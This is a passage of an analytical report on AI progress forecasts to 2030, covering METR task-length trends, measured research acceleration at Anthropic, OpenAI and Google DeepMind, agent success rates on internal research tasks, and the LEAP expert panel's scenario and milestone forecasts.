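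This is a fair criticism of reading job losses directly from the chart. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project could be much quicker. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

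The criticism is less persuasive about the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there were of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A constant ratio between horizons delays a given ability without changing the doubling time. If AI can handle ordinary tasks only one-thirtieth as long as METR's, for example, it is about five doublings behind on them, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. The risk for a forecast is that the gap may widen, because developers can train AI most easily on work that a computer can check.

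The November 2026 update gives some evidence of such a gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Inside companies, agents do less well than their horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that their success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks was 46% in October. But METR found agents completing projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws.

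### The S-curve hypothesis

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons in February 2026, as a rival to the exponential trend, has this form:

h = γσ(δ<sub>1</sub>d + δ<sub>2</sub>)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ values set the speed and timing of the rise. Measured in hours, the horizon grows fastest at the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR estimated horizons of about 100 minutes for leading models at the time, with 94 for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve therefore implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

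The newest model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 173 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR measured a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same original tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 went down to 110 minutes, so that result alone did not refute the paper's curve. The later result for Opus 4.6 did refute it, because even the low end of its interval was five hours.

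The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since they measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon adds 190 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-4's entire five-minute horizon adds less than 30. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, which provide little evidence about a six-year trend.

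The paper's two-part model, which multiplies basic ability by reasoning, held up for longer:

h = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point and then levels off. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

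AI models released since then have not followed that path. In the model, reasoning's contribution can at most double after its inflection point. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a task length of about five and a half hours in June 2026, so the model implies a plateau near 11 hours. GPT-6 Astra's task length of a working week is more than three times that, and the doubling time reported in November was shorter than seven months. Recent gains from pre-training also suggest that basic ability had not levelled off in the way the model assumed.

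Ruling out these two curves does not rule out every S-curve. METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no sign of slowing, and because small changes in data from the early part of such a curve can produce wildly different ceilings. That uncertainty also makes it hard to exclude a high ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up:

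growth rate = r(1 − h/γ)

If the horizon were 40 hours and the ceiling 400, growth would still be 90% as fast as at the start. A doubling time of 4 months would have lengthened only to about 4.4 months, too little to detect in measurements this noisy. But the horizon would never pass 400 hours, or 10 working weeks, which is less than the seven-month projection for 2030.

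## Measurements of real work and research speed inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. Records of that work are useful for a 2030 forecast because they cover ordinary research, which is messier than METR's test tasks, and because they may show whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI tools speed up the development of better AI. At a factor of 2, a company makes in one year the progress that used to take two.

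A steady-progress baseline takes its rate from the past, so it can be too low if research speeds up. If AI tools doubled the pace of research in 2026, the average for 2023 to 2026 would understate the new pace because three of those four years were slower. If the pace then stayed at its new level, a forecaster could correct the baseline by assuming a higher constant rate. If each better model sped up research again, the baseline would be harder to correct because any past average would soon be out of date.

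### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with data that AI companies normally keep private, including the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in each kind of training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. According to the extracts that Zvi quotes, they also conducted about 15 interviews, from which Anthropic excluded its most sensitive topics.

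METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, overall, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They limit this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade.

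Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) summarizes METR's reasons why the speed-up could be smaller or larger than it looks. It could be smaller because the index favours work that is easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

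The result went against what METR expected, which is some reason to trust it. METR had thought a clear speed-up unlikely because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and progress depends heavily on compute. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Much depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph to see whether a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the data. A jump alone did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one fitted quite well. Part of the measured speed-up may therefore be a one-time gain, even if part of it has lasted.

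Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could provide a "roadmap for others to go faster", according to NDTV. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to models.

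A company's wording can also mislead without any false numbers. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the figure was so close to 2. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

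### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old rate, that estimate implies it would have sped up by about a fifth without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was told that AI helps mainly as an assistant and does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

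Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents gave them little thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI made 60% of the work on a project instant, the remaining 40% would still take as long as before, and the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast.

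There is also direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February, METR (2026) reported that in a repeat of the trial with later tools, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Those figures probably understate the speed-up, because people who gain most from AI had become unwilling to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. In a survey three months later, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

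Counts of code are more objective, but they need interpretation too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. A standard economic formula illustrates the reasoning. If output is proportional to the quantity of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work, and that share is one third, eight times as much code gives 8<sup>1/3</sup>, or twice the output. Wordier code or a smaller share would reduce the result.

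One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to a change that OpenAI had already made. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the industry's acceleration that year was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's public scores show no acceleration at that time, but its rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company has sped up once. On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning explains both accelerations, and coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the first.

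METR partly agrees. It thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. It also saw separate figures for Anthropic's pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, so it was well placed to notice a large shift between them. But readers can't see those figures, and the public scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Another explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that this appears to account for much of it, as Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Their finding is compatible with METR's about training compute, because companies also spend on experiments, staff and data. Anthropic could afford to do so, as Todd estimated in the spring of 2026 that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold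 at OpenAI.

The two explanations overlap because some of the extra spending pays for the agents that METR credits with the speed-up. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their view still matters for 2030 because a speed-up that depends on rapidly rising budgets will fade when the budgets stop rising, even if the agents keep getting better.

### OpenAI's two studies

OpenAI has published less about the speed of its progress than METR has about Anthropic's, but far more about how agents perform at particular kinds of work. Its first study, in September 2026, found that agent use had grown very quickly. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI also counted more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since January 2025, but warned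 that its compute supply had also grown.

OpenAI said in the same study that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

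The second study, in November, estimated how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. The top tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day.

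Success varies widely between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents complete on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader groups of tasks, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low scores on code are surprising because programming is the strongest subject on most benchmarks. Code that must work inside a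 large existing system leaves more room for mistakes than a self-contained test problem.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This alone could produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose agents always completed 70% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the routine share rose from 22% to 60%, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% even though the agents had not improved. A shift like this may have happened, since the September study found especially notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

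But researchers also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI found that they were delegating more long and high-level tasks over the year, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. The net effect could go either way. Measuring it would require giving each new model the same sample of real tasks, but OpenAI's published figures come from whatever its staff chose to delegate that month. In the September study, an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

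Staff preferences are better evidence that the tools are useful. In one small poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People still supplied nearly all the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

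The effect on OpenAI's overall progress looks modest so far. Since August 2025, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 for frontier models since late 2024. That ratio is far below Anthropic's 1.9, although OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. The lower ratio fits nostalgebraist's account, in which OpenAI had its speed-up in 2024. It may also reflect a delay, since agents ran 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May, and many of the models built with that extra help have not come out yet.

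### Google DeepMind and the industry as a whole

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

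A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The index is stronger evidence than the interview because it is a measurement, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. But the index ends in October, so AI's help could still have affected later models.

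A forecast for the whole frontier needs the best score from any developer, which can be calculated from Epoch AI's public index. That score rose by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

| Models | Earlier points a year | Recent points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
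| Anthropic, internal index | About 15 | About 29 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, internal index against Epoch AI's trend | 14 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind, internal index | Steady | Steady | About 1 |
| All developers, public models | 16 | 19 | 1.2 |

The internal indexes use different tests, so the ratios are easier to compare than the points. The last row slightly understates the change because the earlier period includes a one-time jump of 4.7 points from the move to reasoning models. Without that jump, the ratio would be about 1.5. In both cases, progress at the frontier has sped up less than Anthropic's, because Anthropic spent part of the period catching up.

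That advantage ends once the fastest company is also in the lead. Anthropic's models set the public records in June and November 2026, and the pace between those records was 27 points a year, close to the company's internal rate. If Anthropic stays ahead and keeps its present speed, the frontier will advance at that rate. If Anthropic's speed-up repeated one that OpenAI had earlier, or if its rivals are now close to the same limits, the long-run average is a better guide.

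### Faster research and slower growth in compute

Research acceleration might also make up for the slower growth in compute that chip supply and spending limits are likely to cause. On the earlier estimates, effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. If progress were 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would grow 12<sup>1.9</sup>-fold, or about 112-fold, a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms and everything else would have to contribute a 28-fold gain instead of a threefold one.

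If growth in training compute then fell to 1.5-fold a year and the other gains continued, effective compute would grow 42-fold a year, and progress would still be about 1.5 times as fast as before the speed-up. With a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, progress would be about 90% as fast as before. A small speed-up combined with a severe slowdown in compute should therefore produce roughly steady progress at the earlier rate.

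This calculation favors AI in one respect, because it ignores the compute that experiments need. A company with many fast agents but few spare chips would have a long queue of experiments. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion. That period also ends well before the years when chip supply is likely to tighten most.

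### Naam's case that real tasks are minutes long

Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks and should use AI companies' records of real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's time horizons from capability scores gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of rapid take-off, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that the gap grew between June and October because the length of real tasks increased much more slowly than the forecasts.

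OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Two points are enough to fit METR's logistic curve, so one can fit it to each month's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

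The October figure at 80% matches Naam's, though partly by luck. He used more data and adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, while this curve extends far below the shortest tasks used to fit it. The check still supports his main point that agents that can often finish a two-hour research task can't be relied on for most half-hour ones.

Naam's claim about growth is less secure. At 50% success, the length of real tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. Only the length at 80% success grew slowly, and it is very sensitive to the share of tasks that no agent could have completed. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible as given, the 80% length on the others would have risen from 15 to 26 minutes, doubling about every nine months. If a fifth were impossible, it would have risen from 19 to 44 minutes, doubling about every six months. Naam finds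 that such adjustments don't change his conclusions much, which is true of the task length, since 44 minutes is still far below the benchmark estimates, but not of the doubling time.

The two measures of time also differ because METR's testers are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know theirs. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Applying the full factor of ten would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold. The true adjustment is probably smaller for many tasks, so a gap remains, but it may be one or two doublings instead of five.

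An agent also doesn't have to be reliable to speed up research. A person can start several agents, discard the failures and correct a promising attempt halfway through. Checking takes time, and OpenAI's staff complained of poor work that needed close review, but they kept paying for more agent work. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with METR's. As an assistant, AI could have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic even if it still couldn't reliably do most half-day tasks on its own.

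For planners who want to know when AI can replace a worker, Naam's 80% task lengths are the best starting point, though they may need a success rate above 80%. For predicting the next model's capabilities, the more important measure is how much faster researchers work with AI. AI that can complete only short tasks on its own may still speed up research substantially, but that speedup would not be evidence that AI can run a laboratory.

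### Epoch AI's test on its own work

AI companies chose which of these records to publish. Epoch AI avoided that problem in the November 2026 test by Hong, in which six recent models did tasks from the organisation's own work and people graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores are about the same.

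Models with the same index score differed by 17 points, which is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of useful work. The test is small and covers one organisation with demanding standards. It also measures models at a single date, so it can't show how fast they are improving. In one case, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor.

The weaknesses were similar to those OpenAI's researchers described. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that let such models choose which results to pursue would pursue some of the wrong ones. Progress will therefore not rise in proportion to the number of experiments until the models' judgement improves or people have time to check every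 result.

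## What expert panels expect by 2030

Records of agents at work cover 2026. A forecast for 2030 also has to weigh chip supply, budgets and the chance of new methods, which a trend line can't do. An alternative is to combine forecasts from several hundred informed people. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this every month since June 2025 through its LEAP panel, whose slow, moderate and rapid scenarios define "moderate progress" in one of its common senses.

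### Who is on the panel and how LEAP combines answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

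For most numerical questions, each person gives a central figure that they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. They also give a low figure, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it, and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the outcome exceeds it. LEAP reports the median of the experts' central figures, so "the median expert" may be a different person on every question. The median expert expects people to use generative AI in 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the median low figure is 9%.

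In the scenario question, each person divides 100% among three scenarios. LEAP reports the average share for each scenario instead of the median, because medians may not add up to 100%.

A single reported figure leaves out a lot of variation. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

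### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used closely matching scenarios in a study of economists. The table combines the two descriptions and adds the LEAP experts' average answer.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
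| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but few original solutions | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance software engineer |
| Physical work | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory |
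| Average expert's answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional was in 2025. Respondents choose the best overall match, since AI may be ahead of a scenario in one field and behind it in another.

AI is already uneven in this way. In software, Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, arguably met the slow scenario's condition in February 2026, although freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks. If the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success doubled every seven months from its April 2026 level, it would reach 40 hours by mid-2028. Steady progress would then meet something close to the moderate scenario's software condition more than two years early. But robots could not do useful housework in late 2025. Two people who agree about every technical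 trend could therefore choose different scenarios because one gives more weight to robots.

### The dispute over what the question measured

Murphy and colleagues first presented the answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A predicted share of the vote is different from a chance of winning, since a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote is usually far more than 55% likely to win.

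Two people with very different beliefs could expect the same share of panelists to choose "rapid". Suppose both expect 90% to choose it if progress really is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 20% of panelists to choose "rapid" mistakenly if it doesn't happen, so the expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%. The other gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects only 6% to choose "rapid" mistakenly, so the expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 6%, which is also 27%.

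It's also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The description of the scenarios was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving ordinary probabilities. The institute kept the figures but corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute asked about a vote because it wants to score its forecasters, and it can count votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Critics suggested asking for both the probability and the predicted vote. That would have been better, since the predicted vote alone doesn't show how likely forecasters think each scenario is, which is what most readers want to know.

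The critics also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress to be the lowest option. Murphy and colleagues summarize it as a plateau near current levels, but the full description includes household robots and AI that can make a song as good as a major label's. People who expected AI to stall in 2025 therefore had to choose the same "slow" option as people who expected large gains. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the range, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

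The wording covers a stall along with other outcomes, so the 28% can't be read as the chance of a stall alone. Calling a demanding scenario "slow" may also have led some people to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. The answers support little more than a rough ranking, with moderate progress well ahead of the other two scenarios.

### What the panel expected in spring 2026

In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers with those from nine months earlier. The question uses a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium,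 such as agriculture.

Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Across the groups, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. LEAP defines this as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039.

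The 2050 date assumes that the system arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. They still show that most experts expect AI to have a large effect on society but consider general AI by 2030 unlikely.

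The task-length forecasts are the easiest to compare with a trend. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks any model could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours.

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI first completes eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply an abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026 means doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only another 1.2 doublings. If AI doesn't reach 8 hours until 2030, each doubling takes 29 to 39 months, depending on when in the year it does. The superforecasters also expected a slowdown, but a milder one.

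The limits on chips and money probably come too late in the decade to justify such a slowdown. The experts may have had other reasons to expect one, but people often give more cautious answers when asked for a date than when asked for next year's value. The median answers to two questions also may not form a consistent forecast. Planners therefore should not treat 2030 as the panel's considered estimate of where the present trend leads.

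The later surveys were about AI's consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other dangers. The tenth, in June and July, covered health, wealth and happiness under different rates of AI progress.

### Checking the forecasts against events

Some of LEAP's forecasts can already be compared with what happened. On 8 May, three days before the spring survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% success. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts'. At 50% success, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was about five times as long. If the ratio was similar for GPT-6 Astra, which can complete tasks of about a working week with 50% success, AI was close to the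 eight-hour mark at 80% success by the autumn of 2026.

An earlier programming forecast proved too low even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and one more or fewer would have changed its score by almost seven points. This makes the score noisy, but noise can't explain why a model reached the forecast level five years early.

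Todd (2026) scores several other LEAP forecasts, including his own as a panel member, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines his results with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
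| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow partly because he placed them halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to 20%.

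A count of misses in late 2026 is biased toward forecasts that were too low, however, because a forecast for 2030 can turn out too low at any time but usually can't turn out too high until 2030. For example, the panel also expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity, and nobody will know for years if either figure is too high. Forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and the one in the table was also too low, though by less.

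The forecasts have been wrong mostly about mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This record is a good reason to raise the panel's forecasts for technical work, but a weaker reason to raise those for robots or the economy.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The median answer was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

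A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, settled the question in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the seven problems and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Todd reports that AI had solved another of the seven two months earlier, when OpenAI published its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

One event can be used to compare panelists' forecasts, but it can't show that 60% was the wrong probability, since likely events should happen more often than not. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower scores are better. The median expert scores (1 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts score below 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter score above 0.49.

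The speed of the result is more revealing than the result itself. A 60% chance over the 15 years to 2040 is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, and anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given the first year less than that. Yet AI solved a first problem about a year after the survey and a second two months later. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

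The panel was right that AI would probably succeed but badly wrong about how soon. Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. A steady-progress baseline is also weak on timing, because we can't use a trend line to predict when a first success will come.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts, but the final sample included only 69 economists and 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, along with 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. With so few replies, the sample may not represent the profession. The team tried to correct for this by weighting the economists' answers by experience and region, but the weighting made little difference.

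Respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match for 2030. The average answers are below, with LEAP's for comparison.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| LEAP experts, predicted vote | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year until 2030. Official and private medium-run forecasts are typically about 2%. Under rapid progress, the economists expected growth of 3.3% a year for 2025 to 2029 and 3.5% for 2045 to 2049. For the same periods, AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%, and superforecasters expected 3.7% and 4%.

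A forecast of ordinary economic growth doesn't necessarily imply slow AI progress. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, not of how fast AI would improve. The economists' reasons for caution included slow adoption, an ageing population and the modest effect of earlier technologies on growth.

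The timing of the question also keeps the first figure low. Even in the rapid scenario, AI only has to reach the described abilities by the end of 2030. The growth figure covers the five years before 2030, so most of the effect would come later. Timing does not explain the forecast for the late 2040s, on which the economists and the AI experts really do disagree.

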